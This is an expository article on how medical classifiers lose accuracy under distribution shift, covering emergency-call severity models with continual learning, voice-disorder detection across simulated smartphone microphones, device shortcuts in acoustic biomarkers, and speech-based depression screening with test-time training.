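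A better way to use the matrix is to compare models tested on the same year. Suppose a model trained on 2010 scores 0.70 on 2010 and 0.64 on 2016, while a model trained on 2016 scores 0.66 on 2016. Four of the six points lost reflect 2016 being a harder year to classify, and the other two reflect the older model's age. Those two points could come from covariate shift or concept shift. To isolate concept shift, the researchers could have found notes with nearly identical content in both periods and compared how often the calls turned out to be life-threatening in each period. They could also have asked physicians to judge a mix of old and new notes without knowing the dates.

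### Updating a model without erasing what it knows

A neural network stores everything it has learned in one set of parameters. Training on new data adjusts those parameters to reduce errors on that data, without protecting the values that made the network accurate on the old data. The resulting loss of earlier abilities is called catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning methods update a model repeatedly while limiting this loss.

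Ferri and colleagues compared four such methods, updating the model once a year. When the notes for 2015 arrive, for example, cumulative retraining fits the model to all the notes from 2009 to 2015. The model loses little of what it learned from earlier notes, but retraining takes longer each year and requires the service to keep every old note, which privacy rules may forbid. Continual fine-tuning starts with the model from the 2014 update and trains it only on the 2015 notes, so the starting parameters are the only source of information from earlier years.

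Experience replay keeps a store of limited size with notes from earlier years and mixes some of them into the training for 2015. Synaptic intelligence stores no notes. It trains on 2015 alone but adds a penalty for changing parameters that mattered before:

$$L_e=H_e+c\sum_k\Omega_k^e\,(\tilde\theta_k-\theta_k)^2$$

H is the usual error on the current year's notes, θ̃ is a parameter's value after the previous year, and θ is its value now. Ω measures how important that parameter was in earlier training, and c sets the overall strength of the penalty. If one parameter has an Ω of 10 and another an Ω of 0.1, the penalty for changing the first is a hundred times the penalty for changing the second by the same amount. The network therefore learns the new notes mainly by changing parameters that were less important in earlier training.

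Three simpler models served as comparisons. The first was trained on the 2009 notes and never updated. The second was retrained from scratch each year on only the latest year's notes. The third was trained on all ten years at once, including future years, which no real service could do, so its result is roughly the best available.

### Performance on later years

After each yearly update, the researchers tested the model on every later year and averaged the scores. They then averaged those results over the nine updates.

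| Method | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated (2009 only) | 0.811 | 0.808 | 0.545 | 0.648 |
| Latest year only, started afresh | 0.780 | 0.718 | 0.644 | 0.674 |
| Experience replay | 0.789 | 0.732 | 0.635 | 0.675 |
| Cumulative retraining | 0.811 | 0.745 | 0.628 | 0.676 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 0.823 | 0.730 | 0.646 | 0.680 |
| Continual fine-tuning | 0.814 | 0.743 | 0.638 | 0.682 |
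| All years, including future ones | 0.818 | 0.724 | 0.697 | 0.709 |

Updating the model helped, but most of the benefit came from having recent notes. Training afresh each year raised the F1 score from 0.648 to 0.674. Continual fine-tuning, which carries over what the model learned in earlier years, added another 0.008, though the two methods' confidence intervals overlap.

The averaging gives late years much more weight than early ones. The year 2019 makes up 31% of the final score and 2010 about 1%, because 2019 is a test year after every update and 2010 only after the first. The averages also combine updates from before and after the new information system. All four continual methods improved markedly on later years once they had trained on the 2014 notes, the first from the new system. Earlier updates could not have prepared the model for the new style of note, because no such notes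 existed yet.

Continual fine-tuning caused only mild forgetting. Its average F1 score on years before the latest update was 0.687, compared with 0.696 for cumulative retraining and 0.675 for the model that started afresh. These figures matter little to a dispatch centre, since its staff will not go back to the old software. Ferri and colleagues also give priority to later years, and they recommend continual fine-tuning because it performed well on those years with little computation.

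### Would a new threshold have been enough?

Judging by its AUROC, the never-updated model ranked later calls about as well as the updated models did, but its precision was much lower. That suggests its scores had risen overall, which would push too many calls over a fixed threshold. Its sensitivity and specificity support this. When averaged with more weight on the early years, its sensitivity was 0.747 and its specificity works out at about 0.74. With more weight on the later years, sensitivity rose to 0.808 and specificity fell to about 0.63.

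If the years are weighted as in the table, about 352 of every 1,000 calls were life-threatening. The never-updated model would flag 284 of these and raise 238 false alarms. The continually fine-tuned model would flag 262 and raise 148. The fine-tuned model has the higher F1 score, but a service worried about missing emergencies might accept 90 more false alarms to catch 22 more life-threatening calls.

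A rough calculation shows what a higher threshold could do. Suppose that the scores of life-threatening and other calls follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is then

$$d=\Phi^{-1}(\text{sensitivity})+\Phi^{-1}(\text{specificity})$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For the never-updated model this gives 0.87 + 0.34, or 1.21, which implies an AUROC of 0.80, close to the reported 0.811. Raising the threshold until the model also flagged 262 life-threatening calls would cut its false alarms from 238 to about 187. That removes more than half of the excess over continual fine-tuning. Yet the F1 score would hardly move, because what the model gained in precision it would lose in sensitivity. The best score at any threshold would be about 0.65, still well below 0.682.

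The bell-curve assumption may be wrong, though. It fits the never-updated model but not the fine-tuned one, whose sensitivity and specificity would imply an AUROC of 0.84 instead of the reported 0.814. If the never-updated model could trade sensitivity for specificity at the same rate as the fine-tuned one, a new threshold would recover nearly all of the difference. The published averages are compatible with either answer.

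The study reports no results for the never-updated model with a new threshold. This would have been the easiest repair to test, because choosing a threshold takes far fewer labelled notes than retraining a network. The notes would have to date from after the software change, so the service would still need to wait for hospital records to label them before adjusting the threshold.

### When the protocol's questions change

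Replacing an information system can also change which inputs exist. A companion preprint by Ferri, Sáez and colleagues, *Deep continual multitask out-of-hospital incident severity assessment from changing clinical features*, used the answers that dispatchers record while following the protocol, such as "shortness of breath: yes", instead of the notes. Over its 1,414,575 incidents, some questions disappeared, new ones appeared and the frequency of others changed.

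An ordinary network has a fixed set of inputs and cannot accept a new question. The researchers gave each answer its own embedding and set aside spare entries for answers that did not exist yet. The network averages the embeddings of whatever answers a call has, so their number and order make no difference. They compared three ways of treating a new answer:

- map it to an equivalent from before 2013, or to a shared "unknown" entry if there was none;
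- give it an entry of its own once it had become common enough;
- write it out as text and use fixed embeddings from a Spanish language model.

In each case the researchers trained on data up to one period and tested on the next, from 2014 to 2019. For life-threatening calls, the average F1 score was 0.571 when new answers got their own entries and 0.561 with either alternative. With separate entries, a network trained from scratch on only the latest period scored 0.573, the same as one trained on all the data so far. The older answers did not improve the score, and the researchers suggest they may even act as noise. Continual fine-tuning scored 0.566, but they recommended it overall because it takes less computation.

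Not updating did far more damage with the structured fields than with the notes. The recommended network beats the original one, fixed after 2012, by 4.4 points. That puts the original at about 0.52, roughly 15 points below the 0.669 it scored on data from its own period. If sensitivity and specificity had held steady, the lower share of life-threatening calls would explain about 4 of those points. The never-updated text model ended up only about 4 or 5 points below the scores that text models reached in 2009–2012. Structured fields depend on the protocol's designers keeping the same questions, whereas the words "chest pain" in a free note remain usable after the form changes.

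### From the archive to the dispatch centre

Ferri and colleagues also compared their fine-tuned text model with the service's protocol on ten common diagnoses. The model was clearly more accurate on the most serious ones, and the protocol was slightly better on some of the others. The changes of 2013 made the protocol more cautious, so it recognised more severe cases but overrated more mild ones. The same changes made the text model slightly less accurate on severe cases and more accurate on some mild ones.

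The research group has since built a tool for the region's 112 emergency line. According to ITACA's *BSDLab researchers develop a new Artificial Intelligence tool*, it combines the operator's note with clinical and contextual data to estimate a call's priority, compares that estimate with the operator's, and moves the call up the queue for review by medical staff when the two differ. The group worked with the company behind the 112 software to integrate the tool. Infobae's *Crean una nueva herramienta de IA que ayuda a mejorar la gestión* (2026) reported the news on 30 May. Neither account gives accuracy figures or confirms that the tool is in routine use.

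Evidence from other dispatch centres is also limited. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, reviewed 18 studies published since 2021. One was a 2025 model from Ferri's group that combined several kinds of data and beat the existing protocol by 18 points of F1 on life-threatening calls. Eleven of the studies developed a model and tested it on past data, but none of these checked the model's calibration or tested it on independent data from elsewhere.

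Better classification may not improve dispatching. In one of the two randomised trials that Lee and colleagues found, an automatic alert for cardiac arrest had a sensitivity of 85.0%, against 77.5% for dispatchers working as usual. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of arrests with the alerts and 90.5% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

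## Detecting voice disorders across 20 smartphone microphones

People who use a voice-testing app replace their phones at different times, so the change in equipment has no single date, unlike the software change at Valencia's emergency service. *Towards Microphone-Invariant Speech Representations for Transformer-Based Voice Disorder Detection* (Ewert, Putze and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much accuracy a classifier would lose on 20 different phones and tests a way to reduce the loss. The phones were simulated by altering clinical recordings, which gives weaker evidence than a live system or a test on later data would.

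### What a phone does to a voice

A microphone's frequency response describes how much it strengthens or weakens each frequency. In *POLIPHONE*, Salvi, Leonzio and colleagues (2024) recorded the same sounds with 20 phones released since late 2018. Some phones, such as the Huawei P30, emphasised the frequencies typical of speech. Unlike the Xiaomi 12X, the Xiaomi 12 and 12 Pro recorded nothing above 8 kHz.

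Software alters the signal further. Noise suppression removes whatever it classifies as background, which may include the breathiness of a disordered voice. Automatic gain control turns quiet passages up and loud ones down, so it can hide that a voice is fading. Compression discards detail to save space or bandwidth. Mathur, Isopoussu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Mic2Mic* that manufacturers choose their own settings for such processing, so two devices can record the same sound differently.

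### Simulating a phone with its impulse response

An impulse response is what a device records when it picks up a single, extremely short click. Convolution uses it to predict what the device would record from any other sound. It treats the sound as a rapid series of clicks of different heights, replaces each click with a copy of the impulse response scaled to that height, and adds up the overlapping copies:

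$$y_t=\sum_k h_k\,x_{t-k}$$

Here x is the original sound, h the impulse response and y the simulated recording. Suppose a device turns a click of height 1 into a 1 followed by 0.5. A sound with the values 2 and 4 then becomes 2, 5 and 2. The 5 is the 4 plus half of the preceding 2.

Salvi and colleagues measured the responses in an echo-free room. A loudspeaker about three metres from the phones played a five-second tone that rose from 20 to 20,000 Hz, and the researchers calculated each impulse response from the original tone and the phone's recording of it.

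Ewert and colleagues applied these responses to sentences from the Saarbrücken Voice Dataset, a collection of healthy and disordered voices recorded with a headset microphone under controlled conditions. About 69% of the voices were disordered. The researchers built their classifiers on Wav2Vec and HuBERT, two networks that had already learned general patterns of speech from 960 hours of unlabelled recordings. They trained each classifier 20 times on the unaltered clinical recordings, using a different random seed each time, and tested it on 323 other speakers.

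### Accuracy on the simulated phones

| | Wav2Vec | HuBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, original recordings | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Balanced accuracy, average of 20 phones | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Balanced accuracy, worst phone | 71.5% | 72.6% |
| Predictions that changed with the phone | 10% | 7% |

The average loss was 2.68 percentage points for Wav2Vec and 2.53 for HuBERT. Wav2Vec lost 12.53 points on the worst phone, the Moto G9 Power, and an average of about 2.2 on the other 19. Ewert and colleagues think the loss on the Moto was so large because its microphone strongly weakens frequencies between 0.5 and 2 kHz, which carry much of the information about vowels. The two Xiaomi phones' missing high frequencies made no difference in this test, because the researchers had resampled all the audio to 16 kHz, which keeps only frequencies below 8 kHz.

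More predictions changed than the drop in accuracy suggests, because some changes corrected errors. If Wav2Vec's overall accuracy fell by about as much as its balanced accuracy, roughly 6% of predictions went from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. In a test set of 323 people, about 32 would get a different result on a typical phone. A patient being monitored could therefore appear to have recovered or relapsed after buying a new phone.

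The predictions also shifted towards "disordered". Because the errors are mostly in one direction, setting a separate threshold for each phone might recover some of the lost accuracy, but the study reports balanced accuracy at only one threshold, so its results don't show how much.

### The Barlow Twins repair

The repair trains the network to give a voice nearly the same embedding whichever phone records it. It adapts a method for images that Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, developed. For each batch of clinical recordings, Ewert and colleagues made a second version with simulated phones and passed both through the same network. A small additional network, the projector, converted each embedding into 256 numbers. The Barlow Twins loss compares the two sets of numbers:

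$$L_{BT}=\sum_{i}(C_{ii}-1)^2+\lambda\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2$$

C_ij is the correlation, across the batch, between number i for the original recordings and number j for the phone versions. The first sum is zero when every number correlates perfectly with its own counterpart, so that the phone makes no difference to it. The network could easily achieve this by producing 256 copies of one number, so the second sum penalises correlations between different numbers, which forces them to carry different information about the voice.

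With only two numbers, self-correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 would add 0.01 and 0.04 to the loss, and two cross-correlations of 0.3 each would add 0.18 times λ. Ewert and colleagues set λ to 0.005 because Zbontar and colleagues had found that value worked best. λ has to be small because 256 numbers have 65,280 cross-correlations and only 256 self-correlations.

Zbontar and colleagues showed on images that both sums are necessary. Their network identified 71.4% of test images correctly with the full loss, 57.3% with only the first sum and 0.1% with only the second.

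A network trained only to ignore phones could also ignore illness, so the total loss for the voice classifier includes its ordinary classification error:

$$L=L_{CE}+0.05\,L_{BT}$$

After training, the projector is no longer needed. The classifier takes a single recording and does not need to know which phone made it.

### Seen and unseen phones

Ewert and colleagues trained the repair on five selections of phones and tested each version on all 20. The table shows the change in HuBERT's balanced accuracy, in percentage points.

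| Phones used in training | Includes the Moto | Original recordings | Moto | Average of 20 phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per manufacturer, no Motorola (10) | no | −0.43 | +6.83 | +1.33 |
| Earliest generation from each manufacturer (5) | yes | −0.17 | +9.12 | +1.55 |
| Released before 2022 (17) | yes | −0.41 | +7.92 | +0.93 |
| All but the OnePlus Nord 2 (19) | yes | −0.41 | +8.43 | +1.15 |
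| Xiaomi only (3) | no | −0.24 | +4.62 | +1.29 |

The first row is the most encouraging because the Moto improved by nearly seven points even though the training included no Motorola phone. Without the Moto, the average gains would fall to between 0.6 and 1.2 points. Wav2Vec gained more on average, between 1.18 and 2.01 points.

The study also measures success by how far the repair narrows the accuracy gap between phone and original recordings. For Wav2Vec, the repair closed up to 76% of the gap on phones used in training and up to 62% on other phones. But the gap can also narrow because a model gets worse on the original recordings. When HuBERT was trained with the phones released before 2022, its average gap shrank by 1.34 points, of which 0.41 came from lower accuracy on the originals.

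Using more phones in training did not steadily improve the average. Wav2Vec gained most when the Moto was left out of training, and Ewert and colleagues suggest that forcing the network to ignore such an extreme device made it slightly less robust to ordinary ones. HuBERT did not follow this pattern consistently, since its best average came from a selection of phones that included the Moto.

### Augmentation and adversarial training

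A simpler fix is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the recordings to the training data and leaves the loss unchanged. Ewert and colleagues randomly left each training recording unaltered or gave it the response of one of the ten selected phones. With Wav2Vec, augmentation did about as well as Barlow Twins on those ten phones, but Barlow Twins improved results nearly twice as much on the other ten. Augmentation might therefore be enough for an app that supports a short list of known phones.

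Adversarial training pursues the same aim as Barlow Twins by a different route. A second classifier tries to guess the device from the embedding, while the main network learns to make the diagnosis easy and the device hard to guess. The main network minimises

$$L_y-\lambda L_d$$

where L_y is the error in the diagnosis and L_d the error in guessing the device. On unseen phones, Barlow Twins narrowed the gap by 22% more on average than adversarial training did. Ewert and colleagues give few details of this comparison.

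Adversarial training has at least worked on recordings from a real phone. In *Robustness against the channel effect in pathological voice detection*, Hsu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on vowels recorded with a high-quality microphone and tested it on iPhone recordings. The area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of sensitivity, rose from 0.845 without adaptation to 0.946 with adversarial training on unlabelled iPhone recordings. Random guessing would score about 0.72, because 26 of the 36 test recordings were of disordered voices.

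The size of the gain is uncertain because there were so few recordings. The iPhone recordings also came from different speakers, so the initial loss was not due to the device alone. About 72% of the voices in each set were disordered, so matching the two distributions was much less risky than for the Coswara coughs, where the share of infected people had changed greatly. *Toward Real-World Voice Disorder Classification* (2021) also used adversarial training, and reports a 13% improvement in balanced accuracy on noisy real-world recordings, while accuracy on clinic recordings stayed at about 80%.

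### What the simulation leaves out

Convolving a recording with a phone's impulse response applies the same filter throughout, so it cannot reproduce automatic gain or noise suppression, which change with the sound. Salvi and colleagues deliberately recorded without software processing or compression, which a health app may not be able to do. The "unseen" phones in the repair test were also simulated, using impulse responses measured in the same room and with the same loudspeaker as those used in training. The test therefore shows that the repair works on new filters, but does not establish whether it would work on new phones.

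Salvi and colleagues trained a network to identify which phone had made a recording. When they trained it on convolved audio instead of real phone recordings, its accuracy on real recordings was 9% lower on average. Convolution therefore captures much, but not all, of what distinguishes one phone from another.

The Moto result particularly needs checking on a real phone. Salvi and colleagues list the Moto among the phones with an almost flat frequency response, which is hard to reconcile with a deep loss between 0.5 and 2 kHz. They also found that the phone seemed to mute stretches in which it detected no speech. One possible explanation is that it muted part of the test tone, which is not speech. The calculated response would then contain a gap that does not affect real voices, and the 12.53-point loss would be partly an artefact of the measurement.

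### Measurements on real devices

Mathur and colleagues played recorded English speech through a loudspeaker in an echo-free room and recorded it with three microphones for small devices at once. A speech recogniser got 23%, 26% and 41% of the words wrong, compared with 6.5% on the original files. The loudspeaker may account for some of the overall rise, but it cannot explain the differences between microphones. The researchers' remedy, which translates each recording into the style of the training microphone before classification, recovered 66% to 89% of the accuracy lost in recognising keywords and emotions.

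In a study of disordered voices, *Influence of recording instrumentation on measurements of voice in sentence contexts*, Awan, Bensoussan and colleagues (2025) replayed 24 recorded voices through the mouth of a mannequin. They recorded the playback in separate sessions with a reference microphone, two smartphones and two tablets, and added the background noise of real examination rooms. Their measurements included cepstral peak prominence, which is high when the vocal folds vibrate regularly and low in breathy or hoarse voices. Its average varied significantly with the device, but for one test sentence the values correlated with those from the reference microphone at 0.97 on average, and at 0.81 in the worst condition.

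The choice of software could matter more than the choice of device. For the same sentence, pitch measured by one common algorithm had a correlation of 0.95 with the reference, while pitch measured by another had a correlation of 0.25. For a different sentence in one noisy condition, the second algorithm gave 15 of the 24 speakers a pitch close to the highest value it allowed.

As with the flu estimates, a fixed threshold can give wrong results even when the measurements are highly correlated. *A Preliminary Investigation of the Reliability of Acoustic Parameters of Voice* compared live voices with smartphone recordings on the Acoustic Voice Quality Index, where higher scores mean a more disordered voice. In the smartphone recordings, the average rose by about one point for both groups, from 1.63 to 2.53 for typical voices and from 4.29 to 5.33 for disordered ones, so the gap between them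 stayed about the same.

The next table estimates how this would affect a classifier that used only the index. It assumes the scores follow bell curves with the reported averages and spreads, and that a clinic sets its threshold halfway between the two averages for live voices.

| Recording and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live voice, threshold 2.96 | 77% | 95% | 86% |
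| Smartphone, threshold 2.96 | 85% | 69% | 77% |
| Smartphone, threshold 3.93 | 73% | 95% | 84% |

On the phone, the old threshold would flag nearly a third of typical voices as disordered. The errors in the simulation were in the same direction. A new threshold would recover most of the loss. The shift is a concept shift, because a score of 3 implies a lower probability of illness on the phone than it did before. *Assessment of Two Audio-Recording Methods for Remote Collection of Vocal Biomarkers* found the same tendency in interviews with smokers. Smartphone recordings had more shimmer and a lower ratio of regular vibration to noise than recordings from a dedicated recorder. According to the study, such values could wrongly suggest an unhealthy voice.

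Repairs also look less promising on real recordings. In the tuberculosis study, which recorded the same people on several devices at once, Zhang and colleagues confirmed that training on three phones helped even when the total number of coughs stayed the same. But none of the established methods they tried for making models robust to new conditions consistently improved performance on outside datasets. Those datasets were a harder test than a change of microphone alone, because the patients and recording procedures differed too.

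### Phone lines, video calls and masks

A phone call usually carries a narrower range of frequencies than a smartphone app can record and upload. In *X-vectors* (2020), a study of Parkinson's disease, participants called a voicemail service from home. The line kept only frequencies between 300 and 3,400 Hz, compressed the signal and delivered it at 8,000 samples per second. The lowest component of most adult voices is below 300 Hz, so software has to estimate their pitch from the higher harmonics.

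*Developing a large scale population screening tool* (2019) detected Parkinson's disease from telephone-quality vowels with a sensitivity of 64.9% and a specificity of 68.0%, a balanced accuracy of about 66%. Earlier studies had reported better results with small groups recorded in quiet booths. Because the 2019 study did not record the same people both by telephone and in a booth, the telephone and the larger, more varied group of participants may each explain some of the difference.

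Video calls introduce less predictable errors. *Comparing acoustic analyses of speech data collected remotely* found that Zoom's default noise cancelling made the recorded loudness drop sharply at random moments, even within a single vowel. A classifier could mistake these drops for a failing voice. According to *Comparison of In-Person and Online Recordings in the Clinical Teleassessment*, an earlier test with a single healthy speaker found that pitch was reliable enough over Zoom, but shimmer, jitter (small variations in the timing of the vocal folds' vibration) and the second vowel resonance were inaccurate.

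Human listeners seem to cope better with compressed audio. Perepelytsia and Dellwo (2023), in *Acoustic compression in Zoom audio does not compromise voice recognition performance*, familiarised 63 people with voices in studio, Zoom or telephone quality and then asked them to pick out the familiar ones. Recognition did not differ significantly between Zoom and studio audio. But recognising a person is a different task from measuring tiny irregularities in a vowel, so a call that sounds clear may still be unsuitable for a classifier.

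A face mask filters the voice before it reaches the microphone. For *Acoustic voice characteristics with and without wearing a facemask*, Nguyen, McCabe and colleagues (2021) recorded 16 adults with and without a surgical or KN95 mask. In connected speech, the masks weakened frequencies between 1 and 8 kHz but not those below 1 kHz. Held vowels did not change significantly. A review, *Effects on communication due to face mask use*, reports that surgical and N95 masks reduce high frequencies by 3 to 12 decibels, which leaves between a half and a sixteenth of the power.

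The effect also depends on who wears the mask. In *Effects of face masks on speech recognition in multi-talker babble noise*, a fitted cloth mask reduced the level of one speaker's voice above 2 kHz by 19 to 27 decibels, but had a smaller effect on the other speaker's. An average filter for each type of mask would therefore simulate its effect badly for some people.

### When the device gives away the diagnosis

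In all these examples, a new device lowers accuracy or distorts a measurement. If ill and healthy people are recorded on different devices, accuracy can also look too high, because networks can easily tell devices apart. After Salvi and colleagues evened out loudness differences between phones, their network still identified the right phone out of 20 with nearly 100% balanced accuracy. When they also removed everything above 8 kHz, balanced accuracy was as high as 92%. Zhang and colleagues found that cough embeddings clustered by device and dataset, while those of people with and without tuberculosis in the same dataset largely overlapped.

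Kechris, Thevenot and colleagues (2024) examined such a shortcut in knee sounds in *Acoustical Features as Knee Health Biomarkers*. They recorded 16 patients who were about to have one knee replaced. Each patient wore one device on the left leg and another on the right while bending both knees. A classifier identified which knees were due for surgery with 75% accuracy, which might suggest that worn joints sound different.

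The same sound features also identified the device with 87.5% accuracy. Ten patients were having the right knee replaced and six the left, so a rule that called every right-device recording "surgical" and the rest "non-surgical" would be correct for 20 of the 32 knees, or 62.5%, without using any information about the joint. When Kechris and colleagues trained and tested only on right knees, accuracy fell to 50%. Halving the data at random reduced it only to 67% on average, so the smaller sample alone probably does not explain the drop. Left-knee recordings still separated the two groups to some extent, and with so few patients the study could not rule out a real effect of the disease.

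A public dataset on juvenile arthritis contained a more obvious shortcut. Kechris and colleagues found a constant tone at about 33 kHz in many knee recordings of ill children but in those of only one healthy child. The tone continued when the legs were still, so the knees could not have produced it. A classifier using only the 30–40 kHz band reached 77.9% accuracy, while classifiers using the other bands stayed near 50%.

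Noise also seems to have helped reveal the recording site in the stuttering dataset. When Jouaiti and Ma removed noise from the non-speech parts, the score fell from 0.89 to 0.66.

The phone simulation cannot show whether Barlow Twins would remove such a shortcut, because its healthy and disordered voices came from the same type of headset microphone. If every ill person used one device and every healthy person another, adversarial training that hid the device would also hide the diagnosis. Changing the study design is more reliable. Kechris and colleagues recommend swapping the two devices at random between legs. Zhang and colleagues recommend balancing devices between ill and healthy participants, since adding more phones to a study can create new shortcuts if each clinic uses a different phone model.

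## Depression screening from recorded speech: new speakers, rooms and datasets

A depression classifier that uses recorded speech must work with new speakers, new phones, noisier rooms and updated speech recognition software. Researchers can check its accuracy because speakers usually complete a questionnaire around the time of the recording. Most studies use a version of the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ), which asks about symptoms over the past two weeks, and count a score of 10 or more as depression. The tests below used research recordings or archived calls, and none followed a screening service in live use.

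### Acoustic and word-based models

An acoustic model uses features of how a person speaks, such as pace, pauses, pitch and loudness, while a word-based model uses a transcript, usually from a speech recogniser. Room noise changes an acoustic model's inputs directly, but affects a word-based model only when it causes transcription errors. Changes in what people talk about affect a word-based model more, as with the tweets from 2020.

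Emden, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable depression monitoring with smartphone speech*, compared text and audio models on 3,151 weekly voice diaries that 284 German-speaking adults recorded on their phones. The best single text model explained 34% of the variation in depression scores, and the best audio model explained 6%. The text model lost the most accuracy when the researchers removed the words that conveyed the topic. Some topics were specific to the period when the diaries were recorded, such as masks, distancing and quarantine. In another group of diaries, people mostly talked about the recording app and its prompts, and their average depression score was 3.5, on a scale where 29 or more is severe. A model could learn to treat remarks about the app as a sign of good health, and that clue could disappear when the app changed.

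Acoustic features depend on the task as well as the illness. In *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression*, depressed patients paused for an average total of 47 seconds while telling a negative story, compared with 17 seconds for healthy people. The patients' recordings were also longer, at 81 seconds compared with 31, so pauses took up a similar share of each group's recordings, about 58% and 56%. An app that limited recordings to 30 seconds might remove most of the difference in total pause time.

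### Replacing the speech recogniser

A new speech recogniser changes the transcript even if the patient speaks as before. The clearest measurements come from dementia research. In *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2024), a model trained on manual transcripts was 88% accurate both on new manual transcripts and on transcripts from a recogniser with a word error rate of 33.9% (wrong, missing and added words divided by words spoken). But the kinds of mistake changed, with sensitivity rising from 83% to 96% and precision falling from 91% to 82%.

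These figures would fit a test on 24 people with Alzheimer's disease and 24 without, in which missed cases fell from four to one and false alarms rose from two to five. Recognition errors may have made healthy people's transcripts look more like patients', though the numbers are too small to be sure. A clinic that changed its speech recogniser might therefore need a new threshold. In an earlier experiment with artificial errors, *Impact of ASR on Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (Balagopalan, Shkaruta and Novikova, 2019) found that missing words did the most harm because they distorted measures of sentence complexity.

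Speech recognition errors may contain information about depression. *Identifying depression-related topics in smartphone-collected free-response speech recordings* (2023) points out that depression alters the sound of speech, which may affect the accuracy of the transcript. A classifier that had learned from those errors would lose that information if a better recogniser were used.

Word-based models can work with very poor transcripts. Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Detection at the Point of Care*, transcribed 1,108 primary care visits that a communication study had recorded between 2002 and 2006. The word error rate was 45% in a sample of 92 visits, though this is probably an overestimate. GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model given no labelled examples, reached an AUROC of 0.774.

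A simpler model, which counted words in psychological categories, scored 0.742 on the doctor's and patient's words together but only 0.557 on the patient's words alone. Its accuracy would therefore depend on whose speech the software transcribed. None of these studies measured how accuracy changes when one recogniser replaces another in a working depression screen.

### Ellipsis Health's tests on new speakers

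Ellipsis Health, which develops speech-based screening, has published two studies of how well its models generalize to different speakers. Both appeared online in 2024, but the work is older. *Robust Speech and Natural Language Processing Models for Depression Screening* (Lu, Harati and colleagues, 2024) has a 2020 conference footer, and the company later cited *Cross-Demographic Portability of Deep NLP-Based Depression Models* (Rutowski, Shriberg and colleagues, 2024) as a 2021 paper. In both studies the company was testing its own models, which predate today's language models.

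Lu and colleagues used about 16,000 sessions from 11,000 Americans aged 18 to 65, who spoke to an app for four or five minutes about subjects such as home life. On 3,080 people who were not in the training data, the acoustic model had an AUROC of 0.779 and the word-based model 0.825. The researchers also compared results by gender, age, ethnicity, smoking, marital status, state and time of recording. Five of the 54 subgroup results differed significantly from the others in their category, where two or three would be expected by chance. The largest shortfall was the acoustic model's AUROC of 0.676 for Hispanic speakers, for whom the word-based model scored 0.788.

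Depression was more common late at night (31% of sessions) than in the afternoon (23%), but the AUROC hardly changed, as expected under prior shift. The recordings came from one app and one collection effort, so the study included a variety of speakers but did not test a change of equipment or procedure.

Rutowski and colleagues took a word-based model trained on speakers with an average age of 30 and tested it on 161 patients from a retirement community in southern California, who recorded 687 sessions.

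| Test group | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New speakers from the younger group | 0.828 |
| Retirement community, all sessions | 0.761 |
| Retirement community, aged 46–65 | 0.782 |
| Retirement community, over 65 | 0.688 |
| Retirement community, same PHQ category every time | 0.82 |
| Retirement community, category changed between sessions | 0.61 |

The average loss of seven points is modest for such a large difference in age, but the loss among people over 65 was twice that. The last row matters most for monitoring patients over time, because it covers the 42 people whose condition changed. Part of the drop is expected, since people who move between categories probably have scores near 10, and it is harder to tell a 9 from an 11 than a 2 from an 18. Emden and colleagues had similar trouble following individuals. In people with at least ten diaries, their models detected a worsening of three or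 five points hardly better than chance.

The company later tested a newer model on a similar group of Californian patients. In *Feasibility of a Machine Learning-Based Smartphone Application in Detecting Depression and Anxiety*, Lin, Nazreen and colleagues (2022) reported an AUROC of 0.82 for the newer model and 0.79 for the older one on this group. The newer model had scored 0.85 on its original test data. Better language models therefore seem to have reduced the loss in performance, but 240 of the 263 participants had a recent history of depression, so they differ from the people a general screen would cover.

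### Test-time training with a masked autoencoder

The domain adaptation used on the coughs needed a batch of new recordings. Test-time training adjusts a model to one recording at a time, without labels, and then undoes the adjustment. Dumpala, Sastry and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training for Speech-based Depression Detection*, applied it in four steps:

1. They started with AudioMAE, an existing network that had learned to fill in missing sound. Its training software turned each recording into a chart of energy by frequency and time, divided the chart into patches and hid 80% of them. One part of the network, the encoder, converted the visible patches into embeddings, and another, the decoder, used these to reconstruct the hidden patches.
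2. The researchers froze the encoder and trained a small classifier to detect depression from its embeddings, using labelled speech.
3. For each new recording, they hid random patches again and adjusted the encoder to improve the reconstruction. They made 20 such adjustments and left the decoder and the classifier unchanged.
4. The classifier made its prediction from the adjusted encoder's embeddings. The encoder then returned to its original state for the next recording.

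The loss in step 3 is the average squared error over the set M of hidden patches:

$$L=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\lVert \hat{x}_i-x_i\rVert^2$$

where x is the true patch and x̂ the reconstruction. Nothing in this loss concerns depression. The hope is that an encoder that has adapted to a noisy room will represent the speech in it more clearly. It could also move the embeddings to a region that the unchanged classifier misreads, so only a test can show whether the method helps.

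Dumpala and colleagues trained mainly on the Vocal Mind dataset, which contains recordings of 559 people talking about their recent experiences. They added background noise to the test recordings only. For the test across datasets, they chose DAIC-WOZ, a widely used set of interviews in which an animated character asks the questions. Each score is the average of the F1 scores for depressed and healthy people, multiplied by 100.

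| Test condition | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 69.4 | 71.4 |
| Traffic | 56.3 | 63.4 |
| Air conditioning | 55.2 | 62.1 |
| Park | 53.4 | 60.3 |
| Living room | 51.8 | 58.6 |
| Echo | 48.8 | 59.4 |
| White noise | 39.7 | 52.5 |
| Other people talking | 35.9 | 47.3 |
| Trained on women, tested on men | 49.6 | 63.1 |
| Trained on men, tested on women | 51.8 | 62.2 |
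| Trained on Vocal Mind, tested on DAIC-WOZ | 39.4 | 48.7 |
| Trained on DAIC-WOZ, tested on Vocal Mind | 44.2 | 56.8 |

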